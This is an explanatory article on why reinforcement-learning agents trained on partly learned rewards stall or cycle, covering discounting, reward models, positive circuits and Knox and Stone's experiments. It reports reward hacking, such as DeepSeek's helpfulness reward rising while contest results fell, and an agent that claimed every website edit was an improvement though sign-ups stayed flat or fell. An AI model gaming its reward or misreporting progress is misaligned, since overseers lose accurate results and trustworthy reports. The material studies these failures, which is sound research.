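# Cycling and stalling in agents trained on a learned reward

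## How an agent comes to optimise a partly learned reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by rewarding its actions in an environment such as a game, a simulated robot body or a written conversation. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to collect more reward in future. Some agents end up in a loop. For example, a robot shuffles back and forth in front of the object it should pick up, or stands still until time runs out. Sometimes this means that training has failed, but looping can also be the behaviour that earns the most reward. This is more likely when part of the reward comes from a second trained model, whose scores are only approximately right, instead of a fixed rule.

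### States, actions and returns

At each step the environment is in some state, such as the position of every piece on a board or the angles and speeds of a robot's joints. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text. The agent's policy is the rule that gives an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, for every state. Often the agent has only an observation, which is a partial view of the state. Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an agent in a maze that sees only what is in front of it, so the same image of a door can come from many different places.

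In tasks that end, one run from start to finish is called an episode. The episode ends in a terminal state, which leads only back to itself and gives a reward of 0 from then on. Other tasks, such as regulating the temperature of a building, have no last step. In many training set-ups, the task can end, but only through the agent's own action, so an agent that never takes that action could in principle go on for ever.

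The quantity that training tries to raise is the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode with later rewards weighted down. If r₀ is the reward for the first action, r₁ for the second and so on, the return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. When γ is below 1, later rewards count for less, so the agent gains by reaching them sooner, though only slightly if γ is close to 1. Murphy calculates that with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts. Discounting also keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) uses a standard result for geometric series to show that a constant reward R on every step of such a task adds up to R/(1 − γ). With R =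 1 and γ = 0.99 the total is 100, and with γ = 1 it would be infinite.

One can also treat 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends after any given step, so that γ = 0.99 describes an agent with about 100 steps ahead of it. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) treats γ as part of the objective, which means that changing γ can change which policy is best. A task with a fixed deadline does not need discounting.

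Training algorithms differ in how they raise the return. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a simple one. The language model writes 16 answers to each question. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the spread of the group's rewards. It then makes the above-average answers more probable and the others less so. The update is the same whether a high reward came from a good answer or from a mistake in the scoring.

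### Where learned rewards come from

A fixed rule can compute some rewards. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, lists checks such as whether a mathematical answer matches the expected one or whether a program passes its tests. When no fixed rule captures what the designer wants, the designer can instead train a model to compute the reward, which is then called a learned reward.

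The most direct source is a person who watches the agent and rates it as it acts. TAMER, a framework that Knox and Stone published in 2009, works this way. In the version that *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (2019) describes, the agent learns to predict the trainer's ratings and then picks the actions with the largest predicted total. A separate component accounts for the delay between the agent's behaviour and the trainer's reaction. Training can take very little human time. In *Deep TAMER* (2017), nine people each spent 15 minutes training an agent to play the video game Bowling, and every agent learned to play at least as well as its trainer.

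Many people find it easier to say which of two things is better than to give either of them a score. So a large family of reward models learns from comparisons, between two video clips of a robot or two written answers. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, give the usual training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

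The model's score is r, and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, and it shrinks as the preferred item's score rises above the other's. Adding 5 to every score would leave the loss unchanged, so the comparisons fix the order and spacing of the scores but not where zero lies. The judge can also be a language model. DeepSeek had one of its earlier models judge each pair of answers four times, kept the pairs with a clear margin, and trained its reward model for helpfulness on the remaining 66,000.

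Demonstrations give a third kind of learned reward, common in robotics. A network called a discriminator learns to tell the agent's movements from recorded human ones, and the agent earns a "style reward" for movements that the discriminator classifies as recorded. *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used only three recorded clips to train a humanoid robot to walk, run and get up after a fall. Its style reward is −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's output between 0 and 1, so the reward is never negative.

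A reward can also be learned from labels. DeepSeek trained a safety model on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled "safe" or "unsafe". Labels on the separate steps of a solution can be used to train a process reward model, which scores each intermediate step and not only the final answer.

Finally, a model can estimate how much of a task is done, usually from video. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys these progress rewards. The training labels that take the least work to produce treat later frames of a successful demonstration as closer to completion, which assumes that progress keeps pace with time. *Event2Reward* (2026) takes a written instruction, an image of the start and a short stretch of recent video, and returns a number from 0 to 1. Other systems prompt a general-purpose model. In one prompt from *SOLE-R1*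 (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Pro receives the previous and current camera views and the last estimate, and must return a new percentage, erring on the low side if in doubt.

### Why designers mix the parts, and how

Designers seldom rely on a learned reward alone. The common form is a sum:

reward = task reward + λ × learned reward − penalties

The weight λ sets how much the learned part counts. Lu and colleagues use this form with λ = 0.5. They reward the robot for following the commanded speed, moving smoothly and keeping its posture, subtract penalties for energy use and falls, and add half the style reward. *T-GMP* (2026), also on humanoid walking, adds up four weighted terms in the same way. For language models, *AutoRule* (2025) adds a rule score to a reward model's score and subtracts a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. That rule score comes from a language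 model that checks each rule and answers yes or no, so the border between rule-based and learned is not always sharp. Penalties for standing still or for going back to an earlier state would take the same place in the formula.

The case for mixing the two kinds of reward is that rule-based checkers tend to reject right answers, while reward models tend to accept wrong ones. Tao and colleagues tested this on 750 responses to 250 mathematics problems whose answers are hard to check mechanically. One strict rule-based checker accepted only 0.3% of the wrong responses but just 10% of the right ones. A better checker accepted 68% of the right responses and none of the wrong ones. A reward model with a lenient threshold accepted 92% of the right responses but also 46% of the wrong ones. A stricter threshold cut that to 18%, but the model then accepted fewer right responses than the better checker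 did.

Rules also often provide no learning signal. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, a rule gives each of them 0, so none differs from the group average and the algorithm learns nothing from that question. The same problem arises in robotics over longer sequences of actions. Zhang and colleagues point out that a signal for success at the end does not show whether the current movement helps, does nothing or undoes earlier work. A learned reward provides the missing signal by scoring every answer or every step.

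Combining a rule with a reward model can work well. Tao and colleagues trained a small model on their combined reward and scored 66.3 on hard-to-check problems, against 57.1 with the rule alone and 54.6 with the reward model alone. Simply adding the two rewards made training unstable. They instead rescaled the reward model's scores separately among the answers the rule accepted and those it rejected, so that the rule still determined which group scored higher.

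*Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) is an older example of how much depends on the way the rewards are combined. The researchers trained agents on three small text games. Each game gave a reward for its task, and a classifier scored how well each action fitted social norms. The classifier had learned from a children's comic strip in which one boy always misbehaves and the other never does. The researchers considered a sum of the two rewards hard to tune, because the policy may favour one reward or settle on a compromise that serves neither. They trained two of their agents on the game's reward multiplied by a score from the classifier. A third agent kept the game's reward unchanged and used the classifier to re-rank the available actions.

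In a game about a bank robbery, an ordinary agent learned the shorter, violent route, while the two multiplying agents almost always took the peaceful one. But in a post-office game, an agent that helped a customer lost the reward for one of the forms it had to stamp, and the multiplying agents hardly ever helped. The re-ranking agent helped far more often, but its game score was around 40% of the highest observed.

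Arithmetic explains at least part of this. An action that earns 0 from the game also earns 0 from the product, however high the classifier's score. Some robotics work uses a product for this reason. In *FMP* (2026), the style reward scales the task reward up or down, so the robot gets full reward for progress only when its motion looks natural, and a floor keeps part of the task reward available while the robot still moves badly. A sum, by contrast, includes the learned reward on every step, even when the task reward is 0.

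In *Manipulate as Human* (2025), the designers set the weight between the task and style rewards by hand before training. *T-GMP* reports that a style reward made its policy less sensitive to the weights, which seems to contradict Al Nahian and colleagues. The tasks probably explain the difference. A robot that walks naturally usually also walks where it should, whereas the post-office game is designed so that the two rewards conflict.

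### When a higher reward means a worse result

A learned reward is a proxy for another goal, and an agent that increases the reward may do worse on that goal. Researchers call this reward hacking. When DeepSeek trained a language model with its helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while the language model's results on programming contests fell. To limit reward hacking, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final training stage, and used no neural reward models for reasoning tasks in an earlier model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

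*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines the idea using a true reward, which expresses what the designer wants, and a proxy, which the agent receives. The pair is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected return under the proxy while lowering it under the true reward. In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms (1 against 0) but less true reward (1 against 2).

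Skalse and colleagues also prove that, when all policies are allowed, including those that choose actions at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies in the same order or one gives every policy the same value. For any other pair, some change of policy raises one reward while lowering the other, but training may not find it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative. Hacking also occurs with rewards written by hand, and they cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which it appeared with such proxies in five of nine settings. But a learned reward adds errors that nobody wrote down, and *What Broke & Why* calls it "an approximation the policy can find the holes in".

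### A world with two cells

A hole of this kind can occur in a very small world with only two cells, A and B. The agent starts in A, where it can finish the task, stay, or move to B. From B it can only move back to A. The designer only wants the agent to finish the task, which earns a task reward of 1 and ends the episode.

Suppose the designer has also added a learned style reward, and the model behind it mistakenly gives a small positive score to every step of staying or moving, although none of these steps brings the task closer to completion. The score is 0.2 after multiplication by λ. There are no penalties yet.

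| Cell | Action | Result | Task reward | Learned reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Finish | Episode ends | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A | Stay | Agent remains in A | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| A | Move | Agent goes to B | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | Move back | Agent returns to A | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Every action succeeds, there is no time limit, and the first reward counts in full. The discount factor is 0.9 unless a later variation changes it.

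Under the task reward alone, finishing at once returns 1, finishing one step later returns 0.9, and never finishing returns 0. But the agent trains on the last column. It can finish immediately, stay in A for ever, go back and forth between A and B for ever, or do either for a while and then finish. Which of these has the highest return depends on how the 0.2 compares with the 1, and on γ.

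## What counts as being stuck, and how to tell its causes apart

An agent that stays in state A forever and an agent that alternates between A and B both fail to finish, and both earn 0.2 per step. The two behaviours still need separate names because a penalty that applies to one may not apply to the other. A stall is a run of steps in which the state stays the same or nearly the same. A cycle is a sequence of two or more distinct states that the agent keeps repeating.

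*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows an example of stalling and one of cycling in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played through text. In one episode, a trained language model repeats an action the game does not allow and gets the same failure message until it runs out of steps. In another, it goes back and forth between the fridge and the microwave.

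An agent can return to an earlier state once without being in a cycle. If it looks into an empty room and goes back to the hallway, it has learned that the room is empty. *TIDE* (2026), a method for diagnosing language-model agents, marks every return to an earlier state, including an action that changes nothing, but counts a loop only when the agent goes through the same states and actions twice in a row. Its Loop Ratio is the share of all actions that belong to such repeats. On the grid game FrozenLake, the ratio was 63.3% for the small model Mistral-7B-Instruct and zero for DeepSeek-R1. Larger models in a family usually looped less, but on the same game Qwen3-4B-Instruct had a ratio of 32.0% and its 30-billion-parameter relative had 37.7%. A low ratio did not guarantee good results, since an agent can fail without repeating itself.

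### When two states are nearly the same

A robot's sensor readings differ slightly from step to step even when it stands still, so the definitions can't require states to be exactly equal. They need a distance d between states and a threshold ε. The robot has stalled if d(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) < ε for several steps in a row. It is in a cycle of p steps if d(sₜ, sₜ₊ₚ) < ε over several rounds and at least one state in between is farther than ε from sₜ. Without that second condition, a stall could also count as a cycle.

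Whether an agent appears to be cycling depends on what the state includes. A walking robot's joint angles repeat with every stride while its position advances, so a state with only the angles would show a cycle where there is none. Adding a step counter to the state would hide real cycles, because every state would be new. The same problem arises for a language model if the state is the text so far, since the text grows with every word and the state never recurs.

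Researchers look for repeats in the wording, the actions or the environment. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, count a response as looping if some string of 30 words or word fragments appears in it at least 20 times. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) looks for the same tool call with the same arguments on three or more turns in a row, and found this in 12.4% of one model's samples. One example is an agent that typed "HEAD NORTH" three times, which is a stall if a wall blocks the way but may be progress if the way is open. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests a safer check that compares each action-observation pair with recent ones.

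Observations can mislead too. An agent that passes two identical doors in a maze seems to have returned to the same place, and a clock on the screen makes a motionless agent seem to move. The designer can usually get the true state from the simulator and use it to detect stalls and cycles, even if the agent never sees it.

### When the loop earns the most

Comparing the returns of looping and finishing, from the same state and under the reward the agent actually receives, shows whether the reward is causing the agent to get stuck. In the two-cell world, looping forever returns 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2 and finishing at once returns 1, so the looping agent has correctly learned the task as the reward defines it. More training will only make the loop more reliable, and more exploration will help the agent discover it sooner. The remedy has to change the reward or the discount factor, because the comparison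 depends on both.

The comparison must include every part of the reward at its actual weight. Finishing gets a higher task reward than staying stuck, so a designer who checked only the task reward would wrongly blame the training.

In a larger task, the designer can't list all the policies but can compare recorded episodes. The designer adds up the discounted rewards of a looping episode and of a finishing episode that starts from the same state. The finishing episode can come from a script, a human operator or an earlier version of the agent. If outcomes vary by chance, both totals should be averages over many episodes.

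If an episode that finishes the task has a higher return than the loop, the loop is not the best policy. A lower return is weaker evidence that the loop is best, since a quicker finish might still beat it. The designer should also score an episode that delays before finishing, because an agent can gain reward by wasting time and still complete its task. In the two-cell world, staying in A for one step and then finishing returns 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1, which is more than finishing at once.

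### When training misses a better policy

If the style model gave only 0.05 per step, looping forever would return 0.5, half as much as another available policy. One common reason an agent would still loop is that it has reached a local optimum, a policy that every small change makes worse even though a very different policy would be better. Training changes a policy in small steps, so it can get stuck there.

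Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, studied this with a reward based on distance to a goal. At the end of an episode, the agent receives 1 if it is close enough, and otherwise minus the remaining distance. Reaching the goal always scores highest, and looping earns nothing extra. But in a U-shaped maze the agent must first move away from the goal to get around a wall, and each step away lowers the score it would get if the episode ended there.

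A local optimum can also take the form of doing nothing. In another task, the agent moves over a 13-by-13 grid and switches cells on or off to copy a picture. Early in training it acts almost at random, so switching a cell on usually increases the distance to the picture, and the agent soon learns never to use the switch. On a building task in the video game Minecraft, agents with this kind of reward stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes.

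Their remedy, Sibling Rivalry, runs the policy twice from the same start towards the same goal. The run that ends closer to the goal gives an estimate of where the policy tends to get stuck. Each run then receives 1 for success and otherwise

min(0, −distance to goal + distance to the other run's end point)

If the trap lies 1 unit from the goal and both runs end in it, each receives −1. If one run instead ends 3 units from the goal and 2.5 from the trap, it receives −3 + 2.5 = −0.5, which is more than it would get for ending in the trap. Under the plain distance reward, it would have received −3. The algorithm always learns from the run that ended farther from the goal. It learns from the closer run only if that run reached the goal or the two runs ended near each other. As the agent gets better at reaching the goal, the reward becomes a plain reward for success, which preserves the original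 task.

In a maze with several dead ends, a standard training algorithm never reached the goal in five attempts with the distance reward, but reached it in all five with Sibling Rivalry. Hindsight Experience Replay, which learns from failed runs by treating the places they reached as goals, succeeded in one of five. Sibling Rivalry needs a usable measure of distance and control over how episodes start. It also works only because finishing already scores highest, so it doesn't help an agent that scores higher by looping.

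An agent can also escape an unrewarded loop by detecting it. *On the convergence of cycle detection for navigational reinforcement learning* (Ameloot and Van den Bussche, 2015) analyses an algorithm in which the agent stores one action for each state and remembers the states it has visited since its last reward. When it returns to one of them, it picks an arbitrary action there and stores that action in its policy.

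They prove that the policy eventually stops changing on every task they call reducible. The test for reducibility builds a set of states, starting with those where some action earns the reward. It then repeatedly adds every state that has an action whose possible outcomes all lie in the set, until no more can be added. The task is reducible if the final set contains every state. The two-cell world is reducible under its task reward, since A has the finishing action and B leads only to A. The proof assumes that an agent that keeps facing the same choice will keep trying every option. The route it settles on may not be the shortest.

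This algorithm treats reward as either present or absent and clears its memory whenever a reward arrives. If the learned score of 0.2 counted as a reward, the memory would be empty after every step and the agent would never detect the cycle. The proof also requires the agent to observe its state exactly, which many agents cannot do.

### When different situations look the same

An agent that sees only its current cell can get stuck when its goal lies between two cells that look identical. It must go right from the left-hand cell and left from the right-hand cell. If it always goes right, it reaches the goal from the left-hand cell but pushes against a wall forever from the other, even though pushing earns no reward. More training of the same kind cannot help, because no fixed choice of action works from both cells. The agent could solve the problem by remembering that its last push failed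 or by choosing its direction at random.

Pipis and colleagues describe a related mechanism in language models that learn by copying examples. The model faces n kinds of situation, each with its own correct next step. The examples take the correct step with probability 1 − p and an easy step, such as restating a known fact, with probability p. A model that cannot tell the situations apart learns the easy step with probability p and divides the rest equally among the n correct steps, giving each (1 − p)/n. With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the easy step has probability 0.3 and each of the others 0.14. A model that always takes the most probable step will therefore choose the easy one, even though the examples took the correct step 70% of the time. If the easy step leads back to the same situation, the model loops.

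Their tests on competition mathematics fit this account. The small model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses when it always chose the most probable next word. QwQ-32B, the larger model whose answers it was trained on, looped in 4%. The small model looped on 51% of its attempts at the hardest problems and 13% of its attempts at the easiest. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes less probable words more likely, removed most of the loops. The small model's answers were still longer than the larger model's, because randomness helped it leave a loop but did not improve its ability to find the right step.

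Better observations do not always help. Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, gave language models a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts that block one another in a hidden pattern. On a real robot, OpenAI's o1 solved 80% of trials with either camera images or an exact list of the parts' positions, but it took 11 steps to reach that rate with plain colour images and 15 with the list. In a simulation, GPT-4o's success rate was 23.3% when it received accurate reports of its actions' results, and about 66% when each report had a 40% chance of being false. Repeated action sequences were also about 26% less common with the false reports. The link between fewer loops and more success is only a correlation, and the simulation used a different model from the robot. Still, the exact list did not show which part blocked which, so the model had to infer that from its past actions,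 and it often repeated the same sequence instead.

To distinguish this cause from a local optimum, one can train the agent to copy successful episodes using only its normal observations. If it can copy them and then completes the task, the earlier training probably missed a policy the agent was able to carry out. If it cannot, either the observations lack necessary information or the model cannot use the information they contain.

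### Repetition in language-model agents

Reinforcement learning can also make a language model's reasoning repetitive without the agent stalling or cycling in its environment. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this the Echo Trap. In one of its tasks, the model chooses once between two options, called Dragon and Phoenix in one version. Phoenix always gives a reward of 0.15, while Dragon gives 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing. Before training, the model produced varied guesses about what the names might imply. After 150 training steps, it produced near-copies of one sentence, such as "My initial intention is to pick arm Dragon."

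Dragon is the better choice, with an average of 0.25, so the repeated answer was right for this game. But performance on both this game and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban improved at first and later collapsed. Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse to training that amplified shortcuts which had earned reward early on. That makes it a failure of training, since the model had already done better. On FrozenLake, with one of their training algorithms, the spread of rewards between attempts at the same problem fell sharply at step 40, but the average reward didn't collapse until step 90. Training only on the half of the problems with the most varied rewards prevented the collapse in that setting.

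An agent can also make no progress while producing something new every time. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent edit a sign-up website over repeated rounds, with simulated visitors responding to the result. The agent said in all 54 rounds that its change was an improvement, but sign-ups stayed level or fell in 56% of them.

When the agent decided for itself whether to keep each change, it kept every one. In one run, the first three edits raised sign-ups from 33 to 104, and the next three lowered them to 91. A stronger model that read all the files and was told to be critical still accepted 40% of the harmful changes and rejected 37.5% of the helpful ones. It made no such mistakes on a second task, where the files showed whether the requirements were met. This was a small pilot with one agent model and three runs per set-up, but the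 contrast suggests that the stronger model lacked information more than ability, since nothing on the page in the first task showed how visitors would respond.

Park and Choi began the work after watching a commercial web service that an agent had run for six weeks. The acceptance rule gave credit for new analysis, and every round it evaluated passed, but the business results did not change. The loop scored well by its rule, much as in the two-cell world, although here the rule decided which rounds passed and did not train the model. A test for repeated states would miss both cases because the files kept changing, so detecting the problem requires measuring the outcome.

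### What to log besides the reward

A designer who watches only the reward curve may mistake the two-cell loop for success. As the agent switches from finishing to looping, its discounted return rises from 1 towards 2. If the plot shows the plain sum of rewards, an episode of 100 looping steps scores 20. The curve can be flat either because the agent is stuck in a local optimum or because it has mastered the task.

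Three further records resolve most of the ambiguity. Task success shows whether the agent finished, judged by a check that does not use the learned reward. Episode length shows how long it took, and is most useful together with the share of episodes that ended only because time ran out. Visit counts show how often the agent was in each state. For a continuous state the designer can divide the range into small boxes and count visits to each box. In a 100-step episode of shuttling between A and B, only two states appear. The three causes should then leave roughly these patterns:

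| Cause | Higher return | Reward curve | Task success | Visit counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The loop earns the most | Looping | Keeps rising | Falls or stays low | Concentrate on the rewarded loop |
| Training misses a better policy | Finishing | Flattens early | Stays low | Concentrate around one trap |
| Different situations look the same | Finishing | Flattens | Depends on the starting state | Repeats begin where observations match |

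Even task success can rise while behaviour gets worse. In *EvoTrainer*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to repair software. Between training steps 75 and 125, its score on hidden tests rose from 29.71% to 33.28%, while the average episode grew from about 36 turns to 76. By step 125, 60.7% of episodes were longer than 70 turns, up from 7.8% at the start of training. A filter for degenerate episodes, such as those that ran past 60 turns without solving anything, caught 194, up from 23 at the start. The researchers also called this an Echo Trap, though their test measures length and failure, not repeated wording. They abandoned this version of the model and kept another that scored 31.49%.

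Detecting when a language model is stuck also requires a measure of its wording. Researchers often track entropy, which is high when a model gives varied responses to the same input. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, found that entropy can stay stable while the reasoning stops depending on the input. To check for this, they take a piece of reasoning and identify which of the current prompts makes it most probable. With 64 prompts, reasoning that ignores its input is matched to the right prompt only 1.56% of the time, the rate expected by chance. Measures of this kind correlated with final task performance at up to 0.39, whereas the correlation for entropy was slightly negative.

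## Why looping can pay more than finishing when rewards are mostly positive

The style model in the two-cell world gives every step a positive score, but a loop can earn more than the goal even when only some steps are rewarded. This can happen when a trainer praises correct moves and ignores the rest. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, who developed TAMER, described this problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012) and later tested it in six experiments, reported in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014).

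### The positive circuits argument

In two studies, most people training agents gave more positive than negative feedback. Thomaz and Breazeal found that 16 of 18 trainers did so in the first quarter of training, when the agent was usually at its worst. Knox and Stone added up the feedback of 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill. Positive rewards outweighed negative ones for 45 of them, and the two were equal for the other person. Eight of the Tetris agents could not clear ten lines in a game, but their trainers still gave more reward than punishment.

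Many tasks let the agent return to an earlier state by walking in a circle or standing still. If most rewards are positive, at least one such loop probably earns a positive total reward each time round. Knox and Stone call this a positive circuit. Knox's lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* gives the simple example of a grid where each step towards the goal earns 1 and every other step earns 0. The return is then the number of steps towards the goal, and the agent can increase it by repeatedly stepping away from the goal and back towards it.

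Mostly positive feedback makes it likely, but not certain, that some loop has a positive total reward. Suppose a trainer gives 1 for each step towards the goal, −2 for each step away and 0 for standing still. An agent that usually walks towards the goal receives mostly positive reward, but no loop has a positive total, because each one contains as many steps away from the goal as towards it. Only data can show how often real trainers' feedback creates a loop with a positive total.

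Reaching the goal ends the episode, so an agent that finishes gives up the reward it could have collected by continuing around the circuit. With a discount factor of 1, a circuit with positive total reward has an infinite return, and no reward for finishing can match it. With a discount factor below 1, the return is finite but can still be large. For example, a circuit with an average reward of 0.5 per step has a return of 50 at a discount factor of 0.99. If no route to the goal has a return that high, the best policy avoids the goal that the trainer is trying to teach.

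### Where looping and finishing break even

In the two-cell world, looping forever and finishing at once have equal value when the discount factor γ is 0.8, the solution to 0.2/(1 − γ) = 1.

| Discount factor | Looping for ever | Finishing at once | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 1 | Finish |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 | Finish |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | Equal |
| 0.9 | 2 | 1 | Loop |
| 0.99 | 20 | 1 | Loop |
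| 1 | Infinite | 1 | Loop |

The agent could also loop for n steps and then finish. If L stands for the return from looping for ever, this returns

L + γⁿ(1 − L)

Every step of delay lowers the total when L is less than 1 and raises it when L is more than 1. The best policy therefore switches at 0.8 from finishing immediately to never finishing, and finishing after a delay is never better than both.

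If there is a deadline and the discount factor is above 0.8, an agent that knows how many steps remain does best to loop until the last step and then finish, because finishing on that step earns a reward of 1 and looping earns only 0.2. The agent's success rate is perfect even though it wastes nearly all of its time.

If a loop gives a reward of c per step and finishing gives F immediately, the two have equal discounted return when the discount factor γ is 1 − c/F. A designer can raise F, but the amount needed grows quickly as γ approaches 1. With c = 0.2, F must exceed 2 when γ = 0.9 and 20 when γ = 0.99.

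### What happened with real trainers

Knox and Stone first tested the argument on mountain car, a task where a simulated car must drive back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. They used 19 fixed reward models learned from earlier trainers' feedback. On each model, they trained new agents for 4,000 episodes at each of 15 discount factors, stopping any episode that reached 400 steps.

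All 19 models led to the worst possible performance at a discount factor of 1, and 18 did at 0.99. Yet with every model, the agent collected more predicted reward per episode at 1 than at 0. Knox and Stone watched the agents from five of the models at a discount factor of 1, and all five were looping. In the learning curves, agents at this setting drove well at first and then quickly got worse, as one would expect if they had found a loop that gave more predicted reward than driving to the top.

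The 19 trainers had worked with agents that considered only the next reward, and people might give different feedback to an agent that looks further ahead. So in a second experiment, 42 people trained agents that used the discount factor being tested. They taught a simulated robot to find water in a grid of 30 cells, where the shortest path takes 19 steps. They pressed one key to give a reward of 1 and another to give −1. A model learned to predict their feedback as they gave it, and the agent updated its estimate of every cell's value about 40 times per step. This kept its policy close to the best one under the current reward model, so a failure to reach the water was more likely due to the reward and the discount factor than to the learning algorithm. Training ended after five visits to the goal or 300 steps.

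Performance fell as the discount factor rose from 0 to 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 and 1. The difference in full success between 0 and 1 was significant (p = 0.0006), though each group had only seven to ten people. The difference between 0 and 0.7 could have been chance. Within each group, every agent that never reached the goal had received a higher ratio of positive to negative reward than every agent that did.

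Some trainers seem to have adapted. At a discount factor of 0, all trainers gave mostly positive reward, while at 0.99 and 1, most gave mostly negative reward. One trainer in the 0.9 group complained that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked.

Knox and Stone then searched each person's reward model for loops and found a positive circuit in 35 of the 42, or 83.3%. The models of all the mostly positive trainers had one, as did those of half the mostly negative trainers. The seven trainers whose models had none had all given much more punishment than reward. The detailed results in both the 2012 and 2014 papers give 35 of 42, but a preview in the 2014 article gives 86.6%. Knox and Stone's shorter paper *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013) gives 66.7%, which is elsewhere the share of trainers who gave mostly positive reward.

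The simplest remedy is a discount factor of 0, which TAMER uses. An agent that never adds up future rewards cannot gain from looping. But the trainer then has to teach the right action for every situation, because the agent cannot work backwards from a reward at the goal.

### Letting the task continue after the goal

Knox and Stone considered making every reward negative, so that finishing would always spare the agent further penalties. They rejected this because it assumes that every ending is a success and stops the trainer from marking some endings as failures. Instead they made the task continuing, so that the agent moves from the goal back to the start and later rewards still count towards its return.

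In the two-cell world, the agent would finish, receive 1 and be back in A. Finishing on every step returns 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.9, that is 10, compared with 2 for looping. Finishing now returns more than looping at every discount factor below 1.

This means the agent no longer loses reward by ending the episode, but some loops can still earn more than finishing. If finishing took ten steps and the only reward was 1 on the last step, the average would be 0.1 per step, and a loop that earned 0.2 per step would again be better.

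The change also makes the overall level of the rewards irrelevant. Adding a constant k to every reward in a continuing task adds k/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy, so their ranking stays the same. In a task that can end, a positive constant adds more to the return of policies that take longer. Knox's general condition is that a shift is harmless if all possible runs from a given state have the same length. Training a reward model on comparisons does not fix its zero point, so if the agent can choose when to finish, that arbitrary zero point can determine whether it finishes at all.

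When 107 people trained the grid-world robot in the continuing version, the earlier pattern disappeared. Success was similar at all discount factors below 1 and highest at 0.99. Trainers who gave more positive rewards no longer had less successful agents, and at discount factors up to 0.9 their agents were more successful. Knox and Stone describe the result at 0.99 as the first known case of an agent learning successfully from human reward while giving substantial weight to rewards far in the future.

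Of the 19 agents that trained successfully with a discount factor of 0.99, 18 could reach the goal from all ten cells away from the best path. When the researchers blocked that path near the goal, nine of the 19 still reached it. Only one agent managed this at 0.9 and one at 1, and none did at lower settings. A low discount factor prevents looping but leaves agents without this ability to find another way.

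### When only nearby values are updated

The grid-world agent could recalculate the value of all 30 cells many times per step. In a larger task that would take too long, so many algorithms focus on states near the agent's current one. Knox and Stone tested this with a version that planned only along 40-step paths from the agent's current position. On the continuing task with a discount factor of 0.99, the median agent first reached the goal after 250 steps, compared with 70 for the agent that updated every cell.

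Positive reward caused a different problem here, because all values start at 0. When most rewards are positive, each update tends to raise the value of a cell near the agent, while distant cells stay at 0. The agent therefore prefers familiar cells to unknown ones, and returning to them raises their values further. The trainer also cannot reward the steps near the goal until the agent reaches them. By the test in the previous section, this is largely a failure of training, since an agent that planned over the whole grid usually found the goal.

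Starting with high values for unknown cells would encourage exploration. But Knox and Stone warn that a robot that keeps trying actions its trainer has punished would seem unable to learn and might exhaust the trainer's patience.

In a last experiment, Knox and Stone added a pit that was closer to the start than the goal was. In the episodic version, constant punishment taught an agent to jump into the pit, because that was the quickest way to end the episode. The agent that planned over the whole grid in a continuing task again did best, but in the episodic version the same planner did worse than the agent with only local updates. Knox and Stone suspect that the agent with local updates was less likely to find the positive circuits. If so, better optimisation of a badly designed reward made the result worse.

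### Feedback as a comment on behaviour

Mark Ho and colleagues, a group of psychologists and computer scientists, explain the same loops differently. In their view, trainers use rewards to comment on the learner's last action, not as something for it to collect. A trainer gives a dog a treat to show that what it just did was right, and giving a second treat doesn't make it twice as desirable for the dog to start again.

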